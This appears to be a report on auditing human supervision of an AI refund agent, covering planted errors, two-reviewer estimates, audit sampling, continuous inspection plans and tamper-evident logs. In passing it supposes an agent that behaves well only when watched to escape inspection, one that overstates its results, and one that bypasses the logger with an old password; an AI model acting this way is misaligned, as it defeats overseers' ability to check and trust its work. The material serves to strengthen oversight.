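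The plants must also stay out of the agent's score, because the agent didn't propose them. Otherwise the supervisor's 45 correct rejections would count as failures by the agent, and the shop allows only four. Her 15 mistaken approvals could also teach an agent like Weber and Taneja's to repeat the planted mistakes.

The software should therefore remove plants before it calculates the score or passes any decisions to the agent, and store the results in the supervisor's own file. The removal must not be visible to her while she works. If her screen shows the total paid that day and the total doesn't change after she approves a plant, she will soon learn what a plant looks like. Updating the total only after her shift would avoid this.

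### Fake bombs in real luggage

Airports have the longest experience with planted errors. With threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. When the screener reports something suspicious, the software immediately shows whether it was a projection. If it was, she has to examine the bag again without the added image. The shop would need a similar rule if it planted an error by altering a live case, because the customer still needs a proper decision.

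In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1,199,838 projections shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. About 2.9 per cent of bags contained a projected item. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint.

Screeners found 79 per cent of the smuggled items, a lower share than of the projected ones. But those with higher projection scores also did better in the covert tests, with the odds of finding the smuggled item rising by nearly half for each standard deviation in score. The projections therefore helped identify who was good at the job, but overstated how many real threats screeners would find. For the shop, a detection rate from planted errors is best treated as an upper estimate, and the error rate calculated from it as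 a lower estimate.

Unrealistic images explain only a small part of the overstatement. In about one projection in six, the item is oddly aligned with the things around it, such as a bomb tilted in a tray where the laptop and belt lie straight. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested 83 screeners and estimated that these flaws raise overall detection by only about one percentage point. Easy bags matter much more, since detection was about 10 points lower when they left out projections onto uncluttered bags. A smuggler would probably choose a cluttered bag. The shop should likewise plant some of its errors in long emails with several orders and poor photographs.

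A reliable score for one person also requires many plants. Buser and colleagues measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners. Reaching 70 per cent reliability took 93 projections per person in the first half-year and 189 in the last, when nearly everyone was scoring close to the maximum and real differences were therefore harder to detect. They recommend at least 80 per cent before a score has consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining. Reaching that level took between 159 and 324 projections per person.

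If the shop planted errors in 3 per cent of a queue of 300 refunds a week, it would take about 11 weeks to plant 100. Its promotion rule is based on only 200 refunds, less than a week's work, so planting has to begin long before the agent comes up for promotion.

Screeners' scores rose during the four years. The screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have begun to recognise the images, since the airport had to replace only a tenth of its collection each year. Buser and colleagues couldn't separate these explanations. A shop that reused its 60 planted errors would have the same problem, and could reduce it by comparing the supervisor's results on old and new ones.

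### Fifty cancers in the normal workload

Hospitals have tried planted cases too. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 100 mammograms, half showing cancers and half from healthy women, into the routine work of 14 radiologists over nine months. The radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising a planted case. The images had invented names and histories, and the hospital blocked them from official use. A radiologist learned that a case was a plant only when she tried to file a final abnormal report.

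In their normal clinical work, the radiologists missed 30 per cent of the planted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12 per cent. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. Evans and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the rarity of cancer in the clinic, where about 1 per cent of cases were cancers, including the planted ones. The laboratory differed in other ways, but the radiologists had more reason to be careful in the clinic, where they believed the patients were real.

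A shop could make the same mistake as a hospital that relied on the laboratory result if it tested its supervisor on a training day, using refunds of which half were wrong. If the supervisor's true detection rate was 70 per cent but the test measured 88, the shop would underestimate the agent's errors by about a fifth. The test would still be useful for identifying a supervisor who can't do the job accurately. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* compares announced tests to calibrating an instrument, because passing doesn't guarantee accurate work in the field, but anyone who fails can't claim to work accurately there.

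Even unannounced plants can make errors too common. In the earlier example, 60 plants among 400 real refunds made up 13 per cent of the queue. With the agent's own mistakes included, about one case in seven was wrong, compared with one in 50 normally, which may have made the supervisor more alert. Spreading the plants over 2,000 reviews would reduce their share to 3 per cent.

Airports welcome this side effect, and use projections partly to stop threats from becoming too rare. The shop can benefit from it too, as long as it keeps planting errors. If it measures a detection rate of 75 per cent in April and then stops planting them, it has no good reason to assume the same rate in June.

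### Two supervisors and one set of refunds

The shop can also estimate how many errors supervisors miss without inventing any. Two supervisors review the same refunds without knowing each other's decisions. The first finds 12 errors, and the second finds 10, including six that the first also found.

The second supervisor caught six of the first one's 12 errors, so she seems to catch about half of all errors. If her 10 errors are half of the total, there are 20. The same reasoning gives the first supervisor a detection rate of six out of 10, or 60 per cent, and 60 per cent of 20 is indeed 12. In general:

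total errors ≈ (first supervisor's errors × second supervisor's errors) ÷ errors in common

Together they found 16 different errors, so about four were missed by both. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals by marking some and seeing how many of those turn up in a second catch. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) describes how to estimate the defect rate and each of two inspectors' detection rates using only the counts of defects found by the first alone, by the second alone and by both. The published results of Utah's pilot don't provide these counts, because the second physician saw only the renewals that the first had questioned.

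The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. If the supervisors had caught five of the same errors instead of six, the estimate would have been 24, and with seven it would have been 17.

A more serious problem is that the method assumes the supervisors find errors independently, meaning that an error one supervisor finds is no easier for the other to find than any other error. Suppose the agent also paid 10 refunds on orders that the shop had already refunded. Neither supervisor can catch these, because the approval screen doesn't show earlier refunds. Their counts are still 12, 10 and six, so the method still estimates 20 errors in total, four of them missed, when there are actually 30 and the supervisors missed 14.

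Public health researchers encounter this bias when they estimate how many people have a disease by comparing two lists of patients, such as laboratory results and hospital records. Someone who tests positive for hepatitis A is more likely to go to hospital, so the lists overlap more than they would by chance. *On the estimation of population size* (2017) explains that this dependence makes the estimated total too low.

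People's errors can be correlated even when they work separately. In an experiment published in 1986, 27 programmers at two universities wrote the same missile-defence program without communicating, and their programs failed on the same inputs more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They ran 48 programs, written by agents from several companies, on a million test cases. Two or more programs failed on the same test in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if the failures were independent. The researchers traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

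The shop's two supervisors could make the same mistake if an unclear sentence in their shared returns policy misleads them both, or if the agent's proposed refund of £64 sways them both. The shop could hide the proposal from the second supervisor until she has worked out the refund herself, and give her information the first one lacks, such as the order's full history.

A second reviewer is still worth having when blind spots overlap. Taking the majority answer of three programs reduced the average number of failures in the million cases from 387 to 131. But the shop should treat the four missed errors as a minimum. It could plant a few errors of the kind it suspects both supervisors overlook, such as duplicate refunds, to see whether the real number is likely to be much higher.

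### When the supervisor rejects good work

So far every rejection has counted as a real error. But a supervisor may misread the policy and reject a refund that the customer should have received. If *f* is the share of good actions she wrongly rejects, the full relation is:

rejection rate = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

Solving for the error rate gives:

*e* = (rejection rate − *f*) ÷ (*d* − *f*)

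In the shop's example, the rejection rate was 1.5 per cent and *d* was 75 per cent. If she also rejects 1 per cent of good refunds (*f*), the agent's estimated error rate falls from 2 per cent to 0.7 per cent. Even a small *f* matters because good refunds far outnumber bad ones.

In the mammogram study, radiologists working in the clinic called 20 per cent of the planted healthy cases abnormal. If they treated every patient this way and three women in 1,000 had cancer, they would correctly recall about two of those three and wrongly recall about 200 healthy women. The number of recalls would therefore be almost useless for estimating the number of cancers.

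For the shop, the easiest remedy is to recheck the rejections. If an auditor finds that two of the six rejected refunds were good, only four were errors, and dividing by 0.75 gives about five errors in 400, or 1.3 per cent. Planting good refunds is a slower way to measure *f*, since the shop would have to plant about 100 to see one rejection from a supervisor who wrongly rejects 1 per cent of them. But it discourages supervisors from rejecting anything slightly unusual, which would catch more planted errors and make them look more careful than they are. A supervisor who rejected 20 per cent of all refunds at random would reject 20 per cent of both the bad and the good ones, so *d* − *f* would be zero and her decisions would contain no information about the agent.

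Wrong rejections also distort the two-supervisor estimate, this time upwards. Suppose two of the 12 errors the first supervisor found were in fact good refunds that only she rejected. Her count drops to 10, the second supervisor's stays at 10 and the number they both found stays at six, so the estimated total drops from 20 to about 17. Somebody should therefore settle the disputed cases before calculating the estimate.

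A promotion rule that counts disagreements also counts the supervisor's mistakes against the agent. If the supervisor wrongly rejects 2 per cent of good cases, an agent that never makes an error has only a 44 per cent chance of passing the 98 per cent test. This problem could become common where AI systems do the reviewing. The models in *RTLReviewBench* rarely missed bugs but routinely rejected correct designs, and asking them for their reasons before their verdict helped more than any other change. An operator that measured only how many bugs such a reviewer caught would think it excellent, even though a good agent under its supervision might never be promoted.

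## Audit sampling: how many decisions to recheck, and which

An auditor can check the decisions of an AI reviewer that rejects good designs or a supervisor who approves bad refunds. At 300 small refunds a week, the shop's record grows to 3,000 entries in ten weeks. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter on quality control, points out that a company can be sure of all its administrative records only if it inspects every one. But rechecking all 3,000 entries would mean doing the supervisor's job a second time, so the auditor takes a sample and has to decide how many entries to draw and which ones.

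### How many entries

Auditors often examine records in which they expect to find nothing wrong, and for this they use discovery sampling. *Using Ancillary Information to Reduce Sample Size in Discovery Sampling*, a report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, explains the method. The auditor inspects a random sample from a large inventory, and a single defective item often triggers some action. If she finds none, she states an upper limit on the number of defective items in the inventory, for example 10 in 1,000, with 95 per cent confidence.

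In the shop, a defective item is a false entry, such as a tick for "photograph checked against order" on an email that had no photograph. If a share *p* of the entries are false, *n* randomly drawn entries are all true with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. As with the clean run of 250 refunds, the auditor sets that probability at 5 per cent, but she solves for the number of entries:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

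If 5 per cent of the entries are false, she needs to check 59 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If 1 per cent are false, she needs to check 299. McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, which comes from a guide by the American accountants' professional body, gives almost the same answer. If an auditor finds no deviations in 300 items, the upper limit on the deviation rate is 1.0 per cent. The limit rises to 1.6 per cent with one deviation and 2.1 per cent with two.

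An auditor may draw a false entry and fail to recognise it. If she recognises only a share *r* of the false entries she draws, *p* in the formula becomes *p* × *r*. With 5 per cent of entries false and *r* at 80 per cent, each draw has a 4 per cent chance of exposing a false entry, and she needs 74 entries instead of 59.

| Share of entries that are false | Auditor recognises all | Recognises 80% | Recognises 50% |
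|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 74 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 373 | 598 |

The Livermore report notes that clients sometimes balk at a sample size like 300, and it proposes smaller samples that use what the auditor already knows about the inventory. That may work for a warehouse, but most of what the shop knows about its supervisor comes from her own entries, so the justification for a smaller sample would depend partly on the record being audited.

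The formula assumes that the record is much larger than the sample, but the shop's promotion rule covers only 200 entries. If 10 of those are false, the auditor needs to recheck 51 entries instead of 59. If two are false, she needs to recheck 155 instead of 299, which is more than three quarters of the 200. Two false entries can change the result, because an agent with six corrections fails the rule but passes if someone has entered two of them as approvals. Rechecking all 200 entries at two minutes each would take less than seven hours, so the shop should do that before a promotion and use sampling for the rest of the record.

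### What a clean sample leaves open

Suppose the auditor draws 59 of the 3,000 entries at random and finds them all true. She can be fairly confident that less than 5 per cent of the record is false, but 5 per cent is 150 entries. If the supervisor ticked the box for forty refunds on a single Friday without opening them, the sample has a 45 per cent chance of including none of them.

The confidence level also covers only the risk that the sample doesn't represent the full set of records. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the US regulator of company auditors, explains that evaluating a sample concerns only whether it is likely to contain deviations in the same proportion as the full set, "not ... the auditor's treatment of such items". An auditor who draws three false entries and accepts them all as true will report the same clean result as an auditor who drew none.

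A sample from the log cannot include cases missing from it, such as the duplicate £90 refund that the supervisor closed without rejecting. To find those, the auditor has to compare the log with other data, such as the shop's payments.

An auditor who searches for false entries will also miss rubber-stamp approvals, because the supervisor really did approve those refunds. To find out whether her decisions were right, the auditor has to decide the cases again.

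### Which entries to draw

The supervisor should not be able to predict which entries the auditor will check. *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes* (Hryniewicz, 2011) lists three unbiased ways to sample a stream of products. The inspector can give each item the same independent chance of selection, take every tenth item, or take one at random from each block of ten. All three work on a conveyor belt, but a supervisor who notices that the auditor takes every tenth refund can be careful only with those. If she learns which refund the auditor took from a block, she can be less careful until the next block starts. The shop should therefore give each entry the same independent chance, and draw the sample only after the supervisor has recorded her decision.

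With a purely random sample, an auditor would spend most of their time on routine refunds. Thomson Reuters' *Sample and test options*, a help page for audit software, describes a common compromise. Auditors test every unusual or significant item and sample the rest in two segments, items with a risk score above zero and items with a score of zero. Sampling the zero-score items makes sense because whoever designed the score may have overlooked a risk.

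The shop could recheck every refund above £500, because one mistake there costs as much as several kettles. It should also draw extra entries from very fast approvals, since a three-second approval may be careless, though speed alone doesn't prove it. The last days before a promotion decision need extra checks because a few entries can settle the result and someone may want a particular one. If supervisors learn that approvals under five seconds get extra checks, some will wait for six, so the shop still needs a random sample of everything else.

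The sample has to include approvals as well as rejections. An auditor who rechecks only rejections, as in Utah's second opinions, can find that the supervisor was too strict but never that she missed an error.

Extra draws from suspicious groups make the raw results look worse than the record as a whole, so the auditor has to weight them. Suppose she rechecks 450 of the 3,000 refunds:

| Group | Entries | Rechecked | Wrong decisions found | Estimate for whole group |
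|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest 200 entries | 200 | 200 | 8 | 8 |
| Earlier approvals in under five seconds | 300 | 100 | 12 | 36 |
| Other earlier approvals | 2,400 | 100 | 1 | 24 |
| Earlier rejections and corrections | 100 | 50 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 3,000 | 450 | 26 | 78 |

To estimate the wrong decisions in each group, she multiplies the share that were wrong in her sample by the number of entries in the group. For the fast approvals, that is 12 per cent of 300, or 36. The groups add up to 78 wrong decisions in 3,000, or 2.6 per cent. Without weighting, she would have reported 26 in 450, or 5.8 per cent, mostly because she had checked a larger share of the entries in groups where she expected more errors.

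The estimate depends heavily on one refund, the only wrong decision she found in the largest group, which counts as 24 in the total. If she had happened to find none, the total would have been 54, and if she had found two, it would have been 102. If she has time to recheck another hundred refunds, most of them should come from this group.

The latest 200 entries decide the promotion. Suppose they contain four corrections, all justified, so the agent meets the shop's rule. Suppose also that the eight wrong decisions are all approvals of bad refunds. The agent then made 12 errors, three times the number the rule allows. Over the whole record, the supervisor caught about 94 of the agent's 162 errors, or 58 per cent.

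### Deciding the case again

In a blind re-review, the auditor doesn't know what the supervisor decided. For each sampled refund, the software reconstructs the case as it stood at the time, with the email, the photograph, the order and that day's returns policy. It also hides the supervisor's name, the time she took and everything that happened later. The auditor works out the correct refund and writes it down before seeing the agent's proposal. Approved and rejected cases reach her in random order, so she can't guess the supervisor's decision from the batch.

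After recording her answer, the auditor opens the rest of the file, including the order's history, the warehouse report and any later emails. She may discover that the shop had already paid this customer. In that case, the refund was wrong and counts against the agent, but the supervisor could not have known if the approval screen didn't show earlier payments. The auditor should record separately whether the action was wrong and whether the supervisor had the information to see it.

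Supervisors and auditors sometimes disagree honestly. Suppose a kettle arrives with a scratch underneath, and the supervisor treats it as damaged and pays, but the auditor would have refused. If the shop always sided with the auditor, it would record her opinion as the supervisor's error. A third person should decide these cases without knowing who gave which answer, and some undisputed cases should be mixed in with them. If he finds both answers reasonable, the entry should stay marked as disputed.

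The shop can then calculate the error rate with and without the disputed cases. If 100 rechecked approvals include three clear errors and five disputed cases, the rate is 8 per cent with the disputed cases and 3 per cent without them. The agent qualifies if both rates are within the shop's limit and fails if both exceed it. If only the lower rate is within the limit, the result depends on the scratched kettles, and the shop should write a clearer policy before it promotes any agent.

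If several people review every sampled case, the shop also needs a rule for combining their answers. Maisano, Ferrara and Franceschini (2025), in *Characteristic Curves for Multiple-Inspector Sampling Plans with Inspection Errors*, compared two rules for inspectors who examine the same products without knowing each other's results. A product passes under the unanimity rule only if every inspector passes it, and under the majority rule if most of them do. The researchers found that the majority rule works well even with moderate to high error rates, while unanimity is too severe unless inspectors rarely make mistakes.

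For example, suppose three reviewers each miss 25 per cent of bad refunds and wrongly reject 2 per cent of good ones, and their errors are independent. If all three must approve a refund, they miss 1.6 per cent of bad refunds but reject 5.9 per cent of good ones. If a majority is enough, they miss 15.6 per cent of bad refunds and reject about 0.1 per cent of good ones.

Majority voting catches fewer errors than a single reviewer would when each reviewer misses more than half of them. If each of the three reviewers caught 13.6 per cent of errors, as Anthropic's testers did, a majority would catch only 5 per cent, because two of them would have to notice the same error. Acting on any single objection would catch just over a third. The shop therefore has to know roughly how good its reviewers are before it lets them vote.

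### Dodge's rule for earning lighter inspection

Manufacturers were relaxing inspection in response to good results long before AI agents existed. In 1943 Harold Dodge, a pioneer of statistical quality control, published a plan for products that come off a line one after another. Hryniewicz and *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958), a paper from Bell Labs, describe the steps:

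1. Inspect every item until *i* items in a row pass.
2. Then inspect only a fraction *f* of the items.
3. When an inspected item fails, return at once to inspecting everything.

The inspector removes or replaces each defective item she finds. For the shop, *i* might be 50 refunds and *f* might be one in ten.

The plan limits how many defects reach customers, however bad the production is. If a constant share *e* of items is defective and the inspector replaces those she finds, the average share she inspects is:

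*F* = *f* ÷ (*f* + (1 − *f*) × (1 − *e*)ⁱ)

Defective items that get through make up *e* × (1 − *F*) of the output. With *i* at 50 and *f* at one in ten, that share peaks at about 2.2 per cent, when about 4 per cent of items are defective. Above that level, long runs of good items become so rare that the inspector ends up checking nearly everything.

This limit depends on a constant defect rate. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that without that condition the plan guarantees a different limit, which is 15 per cent for the same *i* and *f*. Hryniewicz cites later work that explains this worst case with an all-knowing "evil demon" who tries to outwit the inspector. The demon produces 50 perfect items to end full inspection, then only defective ones until the inspector picks one. On average that takes ten items, nine of which reach customers, so nine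 of every 60 items are bad.

Critics consider the demon unrealistic for a factory. An AI agent that can tell when someone is reviewing its work might behave more like the demon, so the shop should at least keep the agent from seeing whether inspection is full or partial.

### The plan with inspectors who miss errors

Dodge's formulas also assume that inspectors catch every defect in the items they examine. *Statistically and economically based attribute acceptance sampling models with inspection errors*, a Virginia Tech dissertation, notes that this traditional assumption simplifies the calculations but ignores considerable evidence that most inspection is prone to error.

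Suppose an agent gets 10 per cent of its refunds wrong. With perfect supervisors, the probability that a given run of 50 refunds passes without a rejection is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. If the supervisors catch only 13.6 per cent of the errors, they reject 1.36 per cent of refunds, and the probability rises to 0.9864⁵⁰, or about 50 per cent.

| With *e* at 10%, *i* at 50 and *f* at one in ten | Supervisors catch every error | Supervisors catch 13.6% |
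|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given run of 50 passes | 0.5% | 50% |
| Average number of refunds before lighter inspection begins | 1,930 | 72 |
| Share of refunds reviewed in the long run | 96% | 18% |
| Share of customers who get a wrong refund | 0.4% | 9.8% |

At the shop's pace, the agent would stay under full review for more than six weeks in the first case and less than two days in the second. The 2.2 per cent limit no longer holds. Maisano and colleagues describe a similar effect in plans that accept or reject whole batches, where inspectors' errors lead them to accept bad batches and reject good ones more often than the theory predicts.

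A longer run would fix only part of this. If the shop raised *i* from 50 to 385, the agent's chance of passing a given run under the careless supervisors would fall back to about 0.5 per cent. The agent would then spend most of its time under full review, but the supervisors would still miss 86 per cent of its errors.

Stricter rules for restarting the count have the same limitation. Hryniewicz describes a 1975 plan by Belyaev in which a failure makes the next run longer, so if the 20th of 50 items fails, the next run has to reach 80. When *i* × *e* is 1 or more, production eventually stays in full inspection permanently. The product is 5 for the shop's bad agent, so perfect supervisors would eventually keep it in full inspection permanently. But the plan counts only the errors that supervisors report, so under the careless ones the product is 0.68 and the agent gets out.

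Other researchers have tried to improve the inspection itself. *Effects of False and Incomplete Identification of Defective Items* describes how to account for the extra cost of better inspection when the first grading is inconclusive. Better inspection helps if the first inspector knows when she is unsure. It would not help with the refund she approved without opening the photograph, because she never recorded any doubt.

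*A mixed inspection policy for csp-t and precise inspection under inspection errors* (于, 游 and 吳, 2012) adds a second, more precise inspection to a plan whose ordinary inspectors make mistakes. It calculates what share of the uninspected, passed and failed items a company should send to the second inspection to maximise profit. For each group, the best share was mainly either 100 per cent or zero, depending on the defect rate, the inspectors' error rates and various costs. The best policy for ordinary inspection was usually either to inspect everything permanently or to stop altogether after the first full inspection.

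The shop still has to recheck a sample of approvals to find out whether rechecking all of them would be worth the money. The calculation requires the defect rate and the inspectors' error rates, which the shop doesn't know.

The timing of an estimate can also bias it. Australia's agriculture department used Dodge's type of plan at the border for imports it considered low-risk, and wanted to know how often they broke its biosecurity rules. Decrouez and Robinson, in *Bias-Corrected Estimation in Continuous Sampling Plans*, showed that dividing failures by inspections gives a biased answer, because the results determine when each stage ends. According to their formula, an estimate made at the end of full inspection is too low on average, since full inspection always ends with a clean run. An agent that gets 2 per cent of refunds wrong has a 36 per cent chance of getting its first 50 right, and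 its estimated error rate at that point would be zero.

The shop's rule has a similar weakness. It looks at the latest 200 refunds, so a mediocre agent gets a new chance at promotion with every refund and will pass at its first lucky stretch. The shop could instead judge fixed blocks of 200 and estimate the error rate from the whole record.

Decrouez and Robinson offer a correction for the timing. They assume perfect inspection, which they call unlikely in practice, but they expect their conclusions to hold without it. Even if those conclusions hold, the correction would not account for errors that inspectors missed.

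### Sampling after promotion

Once the agent pays small refunds by itself, there are no supervisor decisions on them to audit, so someone has to review a sample of the agent's own actions. The size of the sample determines how quickly the shop notices that the agent has got worse. Dodge set *f*, the fraction of items inspected, by deciding how many items may pass after a sudden deterioration before an inspector is likely to find a defect.

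Suppose a supplier's unannounced model update raises the agent's error rate to 10 per cent, and the shop reviews one refund in ten. Each refund has a 1 per cent chance of being both wrong and in the sample. By the discovery formula, the shop must process 299 refunds to have a 95 per cent chance of catching an error. That takes about a week, during which the shop makes about 30 wrong payments. If the reviewer notices only 13.6 per cent of errors, the shop must process about 2,200 refunds, which takes more than seven weeks and includes about 220 wrong payments.

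Several industrial plans, including one in ASTM's standard for continuous sampling, reduce the sample further as good results accumulate. If the shop went from rechecking one refund in ten to one in a hundred, it would save most of the remaining work, but about 3,000 refunds would go through before even a perfect reviewer caught the same deterioration. That would take ten weeks, and the shop would make about 300 wrong payments in that time. The saving could justify those errors for £5 vouchers, but hardly for prescriptions.

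The shop also has to decide what to do when it finds a single error in the sample. Under Dodge's original plan, one error brings back full inspection. An agent that gets 2 per cent of refunds wrong would return to full review after about 500 refunds on average, or less than two weeks. Hryniewicz considers such frequent switching the plan's weakest point. Manufacturers have made similar complaints about a US military standard that tightens or relaxes inspection according to past results. In *An Analysis of the Long Range Operating Characteristics*, Brown and Rutemiller report criticism, especially from Japan, that the standard's switching rules were too severe on acceptable products.

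Dodge and a colleague published two milder versions in 1951. In the first, sampling continues after one failure, and full inspection resumes only if another failure occurs within a set number of inspected items, usually *i*. This version tolerates an occasional mistake but reacts slowly to a large, sudden rise in errors. The second version therefore also checks the next four items immediately after a failure. If the agent's error rate has jumped to 50 per cent, four refunds have a 94 per cent chance of including another error. At 10 per cent the chance is only 34 per cent, so the check mainly protects against large jumps in the error rate.

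When a plan has several sampling rates, the original rule moves production back only one level after a failure, or to full inspection if the failure occurs at the first level. A tightened version always returns production to full inspection after a failure. Hryniewicz considers this version very useful when production may deteriorate at an unknown time. It suits an agent better than the original rule because a new model or prompt can suddenly change the agent's behaviour.

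The person reviewing the sample will see few errors and may start to miss them, as supervisors do, so the shop should keep planting errors. It could also hold each sampled refund until the review is finished, which would stop bad refunds before payment. The software should choose whether to sample a refund after the agent has submitted it, and the agent should receive the same confirmation whether or not the money has gone out.

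## Protecting log entries and checking them against other data

An auditor who samples the log needs to know that nobody has changed the entries since they were written. Old, inexpensive software methods can make such changes easy to discover. But they protect false entries as well as true ones, so the shop also has to compare the supervisor's entries with data she doesn't control.

### A chain of three entries

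A hash function turns any text into a short code of fixed length. The same text always gives the same code, but changing one letter gives a completely different one. With a modern function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code.

Suppose the shop's log has three entries. The software calculates each entry's code from that entry's text and the previous entry's code. Real codes are much longer than these invented ones.

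| Entry | Text | Previous code | New code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £64 refund, approved, 10:02 | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | £90 refund, rejected, 10:05 | 7c1e | b93a |
| 3 | £31 refund, approved, 10:07 | b93a | 52d0 |

A week later, a colleague with database access changes "rejected" to "approved" in the second entry. When an auditor recalculates that entry's code, she gets 0e47. The third entry still contains b93a, so the codes no longer match. Deleting the second entry would break the chain in the same place.

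The colleague could repair the chain by putting 0e47 into the third entry and recalculating its code, which might change from 52d0 to f618. Even with 3,000 entries, a laptop could do this in a moment. The chain would then look consistent, and the auditor would notice the change only if she had kept the old final code, 52d0, somewhere he couldn't reach.

Digital signatures make it harder to hide a changed entry. The logging software signs each entry with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The colleague can still recalculate the codes, but he can't sign the new entries without the secret key, so the shop should keep that key outside the database. Signatures don't stop an administrator who controls the logging software. They also don't stop someone from deleting the last ten entries, because the remaining chain is still valid.

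An outside copy deals with both problems. Every evening, the shop could send its accountant the final code and the number of entries. Neither would reveal anything about customers. After that, nobody could change or remove an earlier entry without causing a mismatch. An administrator could still rewrite the current day's entries before the evening, so a shop worried about this would send the code every few minutes.

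The web uses a public version of this system for certificates, which browsers rely on to recognise a bank's real website. Companies called certificate authorities sign these certificates. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, issued false certificates for Google and other sites, and weeks passed before the public learned of it. Google engineers then developed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that operators can only add to. Chrome and Safari now reject new public certificates that lack signed promises from log operators to include them.

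These logs arrange their codes in a tree. Each code in the bottom row covers one certificate, each code above that row covers the two codes directly below it, and the single code at the top covers the whole log. Checking that a certificate is in a log of a million takes about 20 codes. A similarly short proof shows that today's log still contains every entry from yesterday's. Because an operator could show different logs to different people, independent monitors compare the top codes they receive.

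A false certificate can enter these logs as easily as a genuine one, but the logs are useful because a bank can search them for certificates in its name that it never ordered. The shop can't publish its refunds, but it could send each customer a copy of the logged decision. The customer might then report a false entry, such as a recorded check of a photograph he never sent.

### Cases that never reach the log

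If the supervisor ticks "photograph checked against order" without opening the photograph, the software will seal that entry like any other. The seal proves that she made the statement on Friday and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the statement is true.

Omitted cases are harder to find. When the supervisor closed the duplicate £90 refund without rejecting it, nothing was logged, so the chain has no gap. To prevent this, the shop has to make the logger the only route to a payment. The agent sends each proposal to the logger, which numbers and stores it before showing it to the supervisor. The payment system then refuses any refund without a number and a matching decision. If she closes a proposal without deciding, its numbered entry stays in the log with no decision. This fails if the agent still has an old password that lets it reach the payment provider directly.

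When people can act without going through a logger, an auditor needs some outside count of how many entries there should be. Washington's Metro rail system sends staff on trains to look for heat damage when the temperature exceeds 90 degrees Fahrenheit. According to the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *Audit of Metrorail's Track, Structures, and Roadway Worker Protection Program* (2026), Metro's internal reviewers once compared a summer's records of these rides with National Weather Service data. They found 45 days hot enough to require a ride, but records of completed rides for only 39 days. At least six rides were missing from the record, and nobody had filed the forms that excuse a missed ride.

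Metro responded by checking the following summer's rides against temperature data. But the commission that regulates Metro's safety has since found that the trains travel so fast that heat damage is difficult to see. Temperature data can show that a ride should have taken place, but not whether anyone on board could inspect the track.

### Why the agent shouldn't write its own record

Suppose the shop asks an agent to shorten the time customers wait for a reply. The agent cuts the average wait by 2 per cent but reports a large improvement. A manager who relied on that report would give the agent too much credit.

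An agent can also misreport its work because it misjudges what counts as success. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, researchers gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to work on two unpublished research projects. The agents completed all the engineering without help, but the projects' original authors rejected both resulting papers. The researchers list poor judgment about what makes research publishable among the recurring failures. An agent with that weakness might mark a task complete when a competent person would call it unfinished.

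In a newsletter on AI research, Clark quotes scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory who consider a confident wrong number worse than honest uncertainty, because people who use the number later can't tell it is wrong. The shop has the same problem if the agent writes "refund paid, photograph matches order" in the log, because a manager reading it months later can't separate what happened from what the agent concluded.

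The shop should get each fact from the system that produced it. The payment provider supplies the amount, the recipient and whether the money arrived, and the logger stores exactly what appeared on the supervisor's screen. Sato's Progressive Trust draft follows the same principle. The entry should also include the agent's explanation, labeled as the agent's account, because a supervisor may have relied on it.

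### Data the supervisor doesn't control

The shop can check a supervisor's entries in a similar way, using data from systems she can't edit. Each kind of data can expose a false entry or a rubber-stamp approval, but can also mislead.

| Data | What might look suspicious | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Time on screen | She approves a long email after two seconds | She had already read it in the queue |
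| Files opened | The server never sent her the photograph | Her computer had a stored copy |
| Shift roster | Approvals appear under her name on her day off | She swapped shifts |
| Location | She approves from the office, but her door pass shows no entry | A colleague held the door open |
| Wording | Forty refunds have the same written reason | The form suggests that sentence |
| Workload | She completes 400 photograph checks in an hour | The software saved a day's work at once |
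| Later outcome | The warehouse finds the "cracked" kettle intact | The customer returned a different kettle |

In a Boston criminal case that drew on location data, prosecutors accused four track inspectors of working on private cars at a transit depot while their reports placed them on the tracks. Trains' *Five charged in alleged falsification of MBTA track inspection reports* notes that the depot's surveillance cameras supported the allegation. Prosecutors also charged the inspectors' supervisor, who allegedly created supporting documents for a report he knew to be false. If he did, an auditor who compared the report with those documents would have found that they agreed.

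### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, employs doctors who sign its refusals to pay for treatment it considers medically unnecessary. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that these doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. An algorithm flagged claims in which the test did not match the diagnosis, and the doctors signed the refusals in batches. One former Cigna doctor said it took about ten seconds to sign 50.

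Nothing in the letters to patients indicated this. One patient, himself a physician, received a signed letter denying payment of $350 for a vitamin D test. The test had confirmed a deficiency, and an independent reviewer eventually ruled that the test had been necessary.

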